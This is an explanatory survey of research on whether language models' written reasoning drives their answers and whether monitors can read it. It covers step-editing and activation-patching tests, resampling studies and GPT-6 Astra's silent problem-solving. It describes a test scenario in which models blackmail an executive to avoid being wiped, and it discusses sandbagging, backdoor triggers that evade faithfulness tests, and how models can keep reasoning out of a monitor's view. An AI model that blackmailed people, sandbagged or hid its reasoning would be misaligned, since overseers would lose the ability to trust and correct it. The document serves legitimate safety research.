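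Karvonen and colleagues argue that hint tests are too narrow to represent such cases, because the researchers know the cue and the behaviour in advance. They cite a training method by Hase and Potts that improved faithfulness by 35 percentage points on questions with hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Their own agent, which costs one or two dollars per investigation, can find causes that nobody planted, but only for behaviour that has already appeared in a sample of replies.

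## Lookup puzzles in Qwen3: does changing a step change the answer?

In a hint test, researchers change the question and observe how the reasoning and the answer change. They can also keep the question the same and change a step in the written reasoning. If changing what the step says changes the final answer, the step is load-bearing. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, are a useful case because researchers tested them on puzzles in which every altered step implies one particular new answer. Earlier tests of this kind could only count how often the answer changed.

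### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and replacing the text

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its chains of thought were usually three to six sentences long. The researchers cut them off after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer, to see whether the remaining sentences would have changed it. They also replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.

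Two further tests checked whether the reasoning helped for some reason other than its stated content. The extra tokens might simply give the model more room to compute, so the researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. The dots didn't improve accuracy. The wording might also carry hidden information, so they had a language model reword the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy barely changed. In this model, the benefit of reasoning evidently came from what the text said.

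How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly between question sets. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on algebra word problems. The model probably relied less on reasoning when it could answer correctly without it. Without reasoning, it answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly, but only 28% of the algebra problems. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did. A step that affects one model's answer may therefore not affect a more capable model's answer.

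This approach is limited because a changed answer shows only that an edit disturbed the model, not that the model used the content of the edited step. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. The planted mistake changed 24% to 20%, and the model then reasoned to 6%, which was not among the options. It chose 4.67%. The test counted the step as influential because the answer changed, but 4.67% doesn't follow from the mistake, and the correct option was slightly closer to 6%.

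### Puzzles with a predicted answer

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoided this problem by working out the new answer in advance. Each of their puzzles lists facts about made-up names, which the model can't know from its training, and asks it to follow a chain of two to six of them. A two-hop puzzle of this kind might include these facts:

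- The guide of Dorvan is Melka.
- The rival of Melka is Sulpo.
- The rival of Grunkum is Feddle.

The question asks for the rival of Dorvan's guide. The model writes "Step 1: Melka", "Step 2: Sulpo" and "Answer: Sulpo". To test whether the answer depends on the first step, the researchers would change "Melka" to "Grunkum", delete everything after it and let the model continue. If the model works from the written step, it looks up Grunkum's rival and answers Feddle. If it works from the prompt, it still answers Sulpo. Any other answer suggests the edit confused it.

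Their other test uses activation patching. In a second copy of the prompt, the researchers change the first fact so that the model itself writes "Step 1: Grunkum", and they save its activations at that word. They then copy the saved activations into one layer at the word "Melka" in the original puzzle. The word in the text is still "Melka", but the later layers receive activations that represent Grunkum. If the model uses the step, it should again answer Feddle.

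Qwen3-4B solved 224 of 250 puzzles in the required format, and the researchers tested the steps of those solutions. The table shows how often the answer moved to the predicted target.

| Change made in Qwen3-4B | Answer moved to the predicted target |
|---|---|
| Edit the name in the written step | 88.2% |
| Patch the activations at that name, layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patch the name in the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
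| Patch the same activations in at a random position | 11.3% |

By either test, the answer depended on most of the written steps. The random patches show that inserting the saved activations at just any position does not produce the predicted answer. The patch to the underlying fact gives a rough upper limit on the rate to expect. It changes the information that the step depends on, and the model then writes all its reasoning afresh, but the predicted answer still appeared in only 83% of cases. As expected, patches made after the model had given its answer had no effect. Patches to the written step also stopped working by layer 20 of 36, presumably because the name reaches later tokens through earlier layers.

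### Why text edits score higher

For 111 steps, only the text edit produced the predicted answer, and for 14 only the patch did. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model uses its steps. A model may use an unexpected name in its transcript even if it would otherwise have reached the answer by another route.

Part of the difference may instead arise because patching is a weaker change than editing the text. A text edit replaces the name in every layer, but a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. The patch also doesn't line up exactly if the two names have different numbers of tokens. The patch to the underlying fact has much the same weaknesses, and its 83% is also about five points below the rate for text edits. So perhaps half of the 11-point gap comes from the method rather than the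 model.

The gap was largest on the easiest puzzles, at 20.2 points for two hops compared with 6.6 for six. The patching rate stayed between 75% and 79% at all lengths, so the text-editing rate must have fallen from at least 95% on the shortest puzzles to between about 82% and 86% on the longest.

The number of lookups left after the edit probably explains much of that fall. In a two-hop puzzle, half of the edits are to the last step, after which the model only has to copy the new name into its answer. In a six-hop puzzle, an edit leaves two and a half lookups on average, and the model can make a mistake or return to the original chain at each one.

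This should lower the patching rate on long puzzles too, so something else must be lowering it on short ones. Perhaps the model can follow two facts directly from the prompt without writing steps, and does so unless the text in front of it contradicts them. Testing this would require measuring how many puzzles the model can solve without writing any steps, which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane do not report.

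Qwen3-1.7B solved only 120 of the 250 puzzles in the required format. Its patching rate fell from 68% at two hops to 30% at six, while its text-editing rate was 9 to 19 points higher throughout. The researchers conclude that the smaller model's steps become mere narration as the puzzles get harder.

But the model can reach the predicted answer only if it also gets every remaining lookup right. If it gets each one right 83% of the time, which would roughly account for its solving 120 of 250 puzzles, mistakes alone would lower the patching rate from 68% at two hops to about 49% at six. Only the remaining fall, from 49% to 30%, would suggest that the model used its steps less. This estimate may allow for too many mistakes, since the test included only puzzles that the model had solved.

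### When the model can solve the task another way

The high rates for Qwen3-4B may not carry over to other tasks. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write an intermediate structure, such as a grading checklist or a trace of a program's variables, and then give a result that follows from it by a fixed rule. They then edited the structure and asked for the result again.

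With a chemistry checklist, Qwen3-4B's score matched its own checklist in 92% of cases and the edited one in 74%. With program traces, its answer matched its own trace in 48% of cases and the edited one in 22%. On the same traces, the rates for the much larger Qwen3-235B were 74% and 17%.

Somov and colleagues think the difference depends on whether the model can get the result directly from the prompt. The model has to add up the checklist to find the score, but it can work out a program's output from the program itself and ignore the trace. A model that is better at reading code may therefore depend less on its own trace. The researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so the results might differ with a full chain of thought.

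Most models also followed an edit more often when it introduced an error than when it corrected one. This is a problem for a doctor or teacher who hopes to fix a model's result by correcting one of its steps. The models did much better when they could pass the structure to a program that applied the rule.

### When the last line states the answer

Worked solutions to mathematics problems usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24", so editing tests can exaggerate the importance of the final reasoning steps. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model solutions to grade-school problems and corrupted a third of the steps at a time. Corrupting the first or middle third did not lower accuracy, but corrupting the last third cut it from 97% to 21%. When Garcia removed only the answer line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points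 instead of 76.

Lanham and colleagues had already noticed a version of this problem. In their rewording test, they reworded only the beginning of the reasoning and let the model write the rest, because the final steps almost always state the answer.

Garcia then gave models correct steps followed by a wrong answer line. Smaller models often copied the wrong answer.

| Model | Gave the wrong stated answer | Gave the correct answer |
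|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 63% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 98% | 2% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 1% | 94% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the test varied between models. The 100% figure comes from a version with a stronger false ending and includes answers that gave the false number with a stray minus sign. With a plainer ending, the same 7-billion-parameter model gave the wrong answer 59% of the time. The rate on that plainer version fell to 6% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and 1% for the 32-billion one, so the decline with size doesn't depend on mixing versions.

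The position of the false answer also mattered. When Garcia placed it before the question instead of at the end of the solution, the 7-billion-parameter model gave it only 2% of the time. Most of the solutions came from the problem set, not the model being tested. This doesn't seem to explain the effect, because the 3-billion-parameter model copied a false ending in 69% of cases when it had written the preceding steps itself.

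Garcia recommends three controls for such studies:

1. Ask the question without any reasoning. If the model does almost as well, it may not need the steps, and corrupting them without effect shows little.
2. Record where the reasoning states the final answer.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately.

If the answer always appears in the same place, researchers should also repeat the test without the answer line. Garcia did this with a test modelled on the one by Lanham and colleagues. Only the end of the solution mattered when the answer line was present, but after it was removed, corrupting the middle had the largest effect, at only about 6 points.

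Even with these controls, a small effect doesn't mean the steps are useless. After Garcia removed the answer line, the 32-billion-parameter model still solved every problem, and corrupting any one third of the solution lowered its score by at most 2 points. Without a solution to read, it solved only 30% of the problems. It needed the solution but could apparently make up for errors in any one part, as could the models that recovered from corrupted reasoning.

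The same problem may affect the lookup puzzles. Their last step names the answer, so editing that step changes a stated answer. Last-step edits make up half of the edits on two-hop puzzles but only a sixth on six-hop puzzles, which may be another reason text editing scored so well on the short puzzles.

### Steps written after the model has settled

A step can also fail to matter because the model had settled on an answer before writing that step. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in nine models on seven sets of problems. After each step, they estimated the model's probability for the correct answer using the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into logits as if that layer were the last. They counted the model as committed when the estimated probability was above 30%, and checked whether the answer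 had appeared in the text by then.

The internal estimate and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. In the other cases, either the model seemed committed to an answer before the text gave it, or the text gave the answer while the estimate was still low. Agreement depended much more on the kind of problem than on the model. It was 91% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of logic problems, but only 4% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on a set of planning problems.

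Li and colleagues sorted the mismatches into several overlapping types. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the estimate had stopped changing but the model went on writing what looked like deliberation. When the researchers replaced the text of such steps, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, well within chance. Replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered accuracy more. Cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random one.

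The estimate tracks only the correct answer, so a model that had settled on a wrong one would look undecided. A step can also be part of the model's real reasoning without changing the answer. If a model checks its arithmetic and finds no mistake, the answer stays the same, but the check would have changed it if there had been a mistake. A test on that one chain of thought can't distinguish a useful check from padding.

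Garcia found little sign of early commitment when he stopped two Qwen models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer. After the first step, they were right in about 2% of cases, compared with 56% and 49% after the full reasoning. The problems were grade-school arithmetic, which the models could hardly solve before doing the sums. Li and colleagues found the weakest agreement on planning problems, so both results may be right. A model may also settle on an answer well after its first step but long before its last.

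In some cases, the reasoning may even weaken a model's preference for the correct answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that Gemma-2-9B solved 99% of a small set of logic problems, but favoured the correct answer more strongly when they corrupted a reasoning step and deleted the later steps.

### Letting the model write the replacement

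Another weakness of edited steps is that the model might never have written them itself. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead have the model write the alternatives. To test a sentence, they have the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. From the first group, they keep only the continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original. They then compare how often each final answer occurs with and without the original sentence.

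The difference between the two sets of answers is

D = Σ p(a) · ln[p(a) / q(a)]

where p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a without the sentence, and q(a) is the share with it. Suppose 40% of continuations end on the correct answer without the sentence and 80% do with it, and all the others give the same wrong answer. Then D is 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2), or 0.38. A sentence that makes no difference scores 0.

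Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote to hard math problems. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence. Calculations had less influence, probably because the model would have made most of them anyway once it chose a plan. When the researchers instead stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, calculations seemed the most important.

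One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led it to 419,430 and the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal this rise, because the model had changed its plan but had not yet done the conversion.

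A follow-up, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025), compared resampled sentences with handwritten ones. It used a test scenario in which a model reads company emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models blackmail the executive. The researchers took reasoning that had led to blackmail and inserted new sentences, such as ones expressing doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other chains of thought had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model often ignored or quickly overrode sentences that didn't fit its train of thought.

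When a handwritten edit to a step has no effect, the step may not matter, or the model may have treated the edit as out of place. This is probably less of a problem in the lookup puzzles, since one made-up name fits a step about as well as another.

Removing a sentence may also fail to remove its idea, because the model makes the same point later. Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the reasoning, and counted the rounds this took. In the blackmail scenario, statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four rounds. Removing them entirely changed the outcome by a D of only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, that is about the size of a shift from 50% to 53%. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence.

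The test found no evidence that the model's stated motive, saving itself, drove its decision to blackmail the executive, although a reader of these chains of thought would naturally conclude that it did. The researchers note that a motive might still act inside the network without depending on the sentences that state it.

### How an unmentioned hint changes the steps

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to find out where in the reasoning a hint takes effect. They gave multiple-choice questions, with a professor's wrong opinion attached as a hint, to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then put the first sentence of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with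 the first two sentences, the first three and so on.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as the researchers transplanted more of the reasoning. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint, so it was less likely to stop and reconsider. The researchers call this nudged reasoning. Each step may look reasonable, but the hint has made the model a little more likely to choose steps that favour one answer. A monitor looking for one false statement might find nothing to flag.

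A similar pattern appeared when Qwen3-8B decided whether to invite job applicants to interview. The CVs were identical except for names that suggested a Black woman or a white man. The names changed how often certain points appeared in the reasoning, such as that the applicant was overqualified. Averaged over eight CVs, differences in which points appeared accounted for 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision, although the effect through the reasoning was statistically significant for only five of the CVs. The reasoning therefore affected the decision, but a reader could not have seen the bias in any one chain of thought.

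Resampling takes a lot of compute. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence, each about half as long as the original solution on average, takes roughly 30 million tokens per solution. Macar and colleagues therefore recommend the method for later analysis rather than for monitoring models as they run.

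### The same tests with a trigger present

Editing and resampling change the reasoning but not the prompt, so they measure how much the steps matter for that prompt. A step that the answer depends on for ordinary prompts may have no influence when a trigger is present.

Suppose someone gave Qwen3-4B a backdoor that made it refuse to answer whenever the prompt contained a certain phrase. Text edits would still change 88.2% of answers to the predicted target on puzzles without the phrase, but none on puzzles with it. If the phrase were rare, the model would still pass the test, and its answers really would depend on its steps for almost every puzzle.

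Patching and other tests inside the network have the same limitation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used sparse autoencoders to find internal components that were active both when a model answered directly and when it reasoned first. Removing these shared components made the answer much less probable, but some of the influential ones didn't correspond to anything in the written reasoning. Editing the text can't test those components, and a trigger could act through one of them.

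A tester who suspects a particular trigger can repeat the edits with that trigger in the prompt, similar to swapping DeepSeek-R1's plans under the Falun Gong prompt. But if the trigger works by changing the reasoning, the model would pass even this test. The steps in the professor experiment did lead to the hinted answer, so a model could pass an editing test with the hint present.

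## GPT-6 Astra: hard problems solved without written working

Qwen3-4B solved its lookup puzzles by writing down each step. GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model that OpenAI released in 2026, can solve similar puzzles without writing any steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra answered all 1,000 puzzles correctly without a chain of thought (no-CoT), including those with ten lookups in a row. If Astra did write out the steps, they could all be right and still have no influence on its answer.

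Astra can also do much harder work, presumably with written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives it a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A monitor needs to know how much of such work the model still has to write down. (GPT-6.2 Astra is a later model, and results for GPT-6 Astra may not carry over to it.)

### Forty minutes of mathematics

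In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out their working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The limit for earlier models in the tests was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

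Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a broader but less certain estimate of what models can do without written reasoning. It uses the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Across 43 benchmarks, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

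*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* applied the method to Astra by fitting a curve to its success rates on tasks of different lengths. One of the fits amounts to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / 18.7)^0.554)

where t is the number of minutes a person would need. At 18.7 minutes the probability is 50%. The curve is shallow, so the probability is only 59% at 10 minutes and doesn't reach 80% until the tasks are as short as a minute and a half. A horizon of 19 minutes therefore doesn't mean that Astra reliably solves ten-minute problems without writing.

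The fit also depends on a questionable assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail, and the real data alone gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. A reader objected that the fitted curve predicted otherwise and asked for other evidence. The reply was that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, and that no curve is informative when a model solves nearly everything. Other versions of the assumption gave estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. The researchers guess that the horizon is 15 to 40 minutes.

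Astra's improvement over GPT-5.5 was also very uneven.

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Going from 3 minutes to 15 takes 2.3 doublings, and going from 3 to 40 takes 3.7. At the earlier pace, that would have taken two to four years. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. They tested Astra in September 2026.

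Memorization could explain some of the jump. If the competition problems or very similar ones were in Astra's training data, the model might have recalled answers that a student would need 40 minutes to work out.

### An answer that could have come either way

If a model can answer correctly without writing out its reasoning, it already gives the right answer a high probability from the prompt x alone. It can then write a sound chain of thought c and still take the answer from x, in which case a mistake in c would not change the answer. But a model that can answer from x alone may still use c once it has written it.

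Astra solved 77% of the competition problems without written reasoning, which limits how many of its correct answers can have bypassed the reasoning when it was available. Suppose Astra would solve 95% with reasoning, including all of that 77%. Then 18 of every 95 correct answers needed the chain of thought, and the other 77 may or may not have used it. GPT-5.5 solved only 39% without reasoning, so if it also reached 95% with reasoning, at least 56 of every 95 correct answers would have needed it. Testing a model without reasoning can establish only the minimum number of answers that needed it. To learn whether the remaining answers used the reasoning, researchers would have to edit the steps or change the prompt.

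Part of the benefit of a long chain of thought might come from its length rather than its content. Without written reasoning, Astra scored about 12 points higher on competition mathematics when the researchers added 500 irrelevant counting tokens to the prompt. Lanham and colleagues had found no such benefit from rows of dots in their 2023 model. Astra can apparently use extra tokens for computation regardless of their content. The counting tokens were in the prompt, though, so the result doesn't show how much length helps when Astra writes its own reasoning.

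Astra's ability to solve hard problems without written working matters little for a simple trigger phrase, since much weaker models can already act on one without writing anything. It matters more when a cue takes work to interpret, like METR's coded clues, some of which Astra could probably decode silently. Astra might also be able to silently work out a subtly flawed answer that looks right. It might still write this work out, though, since Dhoot and colleagues found that models often write out calculations they could do silently.

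Readers of the time-horizon estimate disagreed about how dangerous this is. One thought that even four minutes' worth of silent planning would let a model consider a harmful goal and choose harmless-looking first steps. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes' worth isn't enough for ambitious long-term plans if AI companies are moderately competent, but found the trend extremely concerning.

### OpenAI's monitorability suite

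Developers can also directly measure how much information a monitor gets from the reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical monitor as a frontier AI agent that reviews another agent's actions and reasoning text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of such monitoring across 24 test environments.

There are three kinds of evaluation. Intervention evaluations change something in the model's environment, much as the paired-prompt test adds a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed. Process evaluations use tasks with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Experts list the possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. Outcome-property evaluations ask the monitor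 to predict a property of the output that researchers can check, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The suite's score, which *Monitoring Monitorability* calls g-mean², is

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

If a monitor catches 80% of the cases that have the property and clears 95% of those that don't, it scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25.

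Two monitors with the same score can raise very different numbers of false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are bad. The monitor in the example would catch 80 of them and raise 4,995 false alarms. A monitor with the two rates reversed would also score 0.76, but it would catch 95 and raise 19,980 false alarms.

In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the datasets. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, also corrected a flaw in the scoring of the intervention evaluations. For each problem, the researchers sample the model 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, and estimate the effect as

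effect = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of replies that show the behaviour with and without the intervention. They had kept every problem with a positive estimate. But when an intervention does nothing, chance alone makes the estimate positive about half the time, and the monitor then loses points for failing to find a cause that doesn't exist.

The new method uses 18 of every 30 samples to decide whether to keep a problem and the other 12 to score it. The effect in the first group must exceed 1.96 times its standard error, which happens by chance about one time in 40. The effect in the second group must also be positive, so only about one in 80 problems with no real effect passes both tests.

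Late in a large training run, the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The score for detecting sandbagging had seemed to fall at that stage because the monitor was losing points over ordinary mistakes, not because the model was learning to conceal it. With the new method, too few problems showed a reliable effect to justify reporting a score for that stage.

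Guan and colleagues measure monitorability instead of faithfulness because they consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement. For example, a model doing long multiplication may leave 2 × 2 = 4 out of its written reasoning, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow. Astra may be able to omit much larger steps. A monitor that can't solve a 40-minute problem itself might not be able to tell whether a sudden answer came from legitimate working or from a cue.

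### Astra's result and a possible cause

Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessors' in OpenAI's tests. The model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to the technology news site The Stack. Even monitors with the full context did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, at most output lengths.

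OpenAI cautions in its safety overview that most of the evidence that Astra could evade monitoring comes from tests in which it was instructed to do so. OpenAI has also seen no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning inside unrelated text, so it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But if the 40-minute figure is right, Astra can do quite difficult tasks with little written reasoning.

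OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for causes. It studied two abilities that could make monitoring harder, reasoning without a chain of thought and controlling what the chain of thought contains. The first improved as perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before any further training:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

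where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave every one a probability of 1/4, its perplexity would be 4, and a better model would have a lower figure.

One plausible reason for the connection is that much of the text models learn from gives a result without the working behind it. To predict the result, a model has to do some of the working in its layers. If this is the reason, developers can make a model harder to monitor just by making it better at predicting text.

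OpenAI found that some changes to the architecture also improve reasoning without written steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues the same and notes reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model runs some of its layers more than once before it writes the next token. If 40 layers run twice, a calculation can pass through 80 stages instead of 40 before any of it has to appear as text. This weakens the argument of Korbak and colleagues that long serial calculations must go through the chain of thought, because a looped model can do longer calculations without it.

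OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. But it calls a model's ability to reason silently and its ability to control what it writes imperfect proxies for this, since a model may have both abilities and not use either when it matters.

### Evidence for keeping the reasoning readable

OpenAI's results from December 2025 were more encouraging. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and answers, and models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. In two large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little.

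OpenAI also trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could perform nearly as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute needed for the longer reasoning a monitorability tax. OpenAI did only one training run for each model size, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend.

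Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had meaningfully used a hint, also improved monitorability. Most of the improvement came from the reasoning it wrote before replying, which was more informative than the reply alone. In one test of sycophancy, however, monitorability was very low.

The evidence on how well models can control their written reasoning has changed during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on instructions about their reasoning, such as to write only in lower case. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, and often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing. Longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both made control worse. One small OLMo-3 model's control score fell by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics.

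By November, OpenAI was reporting that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their reasoning. The effect may depend on what the training rewards, and results from a small model trained only on mathematics may not carry over to a frontier model. According to 凤凰网, AISI's tests also found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. The models still struggled to do this when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, and the tests didn't measure how often models do it without instructions. AISI considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

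A backdoor doesn't require this kind of control, because its maker can train the model to keep its reasoning clean, as Zeng and colleagues did.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline by training for readable reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information, which is zero if the output's probability doesn't depend on the reasoning. The method uses no monitor during training, so the model isn't rewarded for fooling one. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training, for instance by being compressed. It also helped monitors predict unsafe replies from models whose reasoning hadn't been degraded.

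This training would discourage a model from finishing one argument and then giving an unrelated answer. But as with the sleeper agents, it could correct a triggered answer only if the trigger, or something close to it, appeared in the training prompts.

### Translating activations into text

If models write down less of their reasoning, monitors will need another source of information. draganover reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring. One approach is to translate a model's activations into sentences that a person or another model can read. A translation could reveal a cue nobody had thought to look for, whereas a linear probe detects one property chosen in advance.

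A fluent translation can still be wrong, as some of the self-descriptions from Shenoy and colleagues' add-on were. Even an accurate translation might describe information that doesn't affect the answer. In Gaperon, for example, some components detected the French trigger but didn't drive the switch.

Researchers could test for this effect by patching the translated activations. DeepSeek-R1 would be a good subject because a translation made at the end of a finished plan for a Falun Gong website might already mention the coming refusal.
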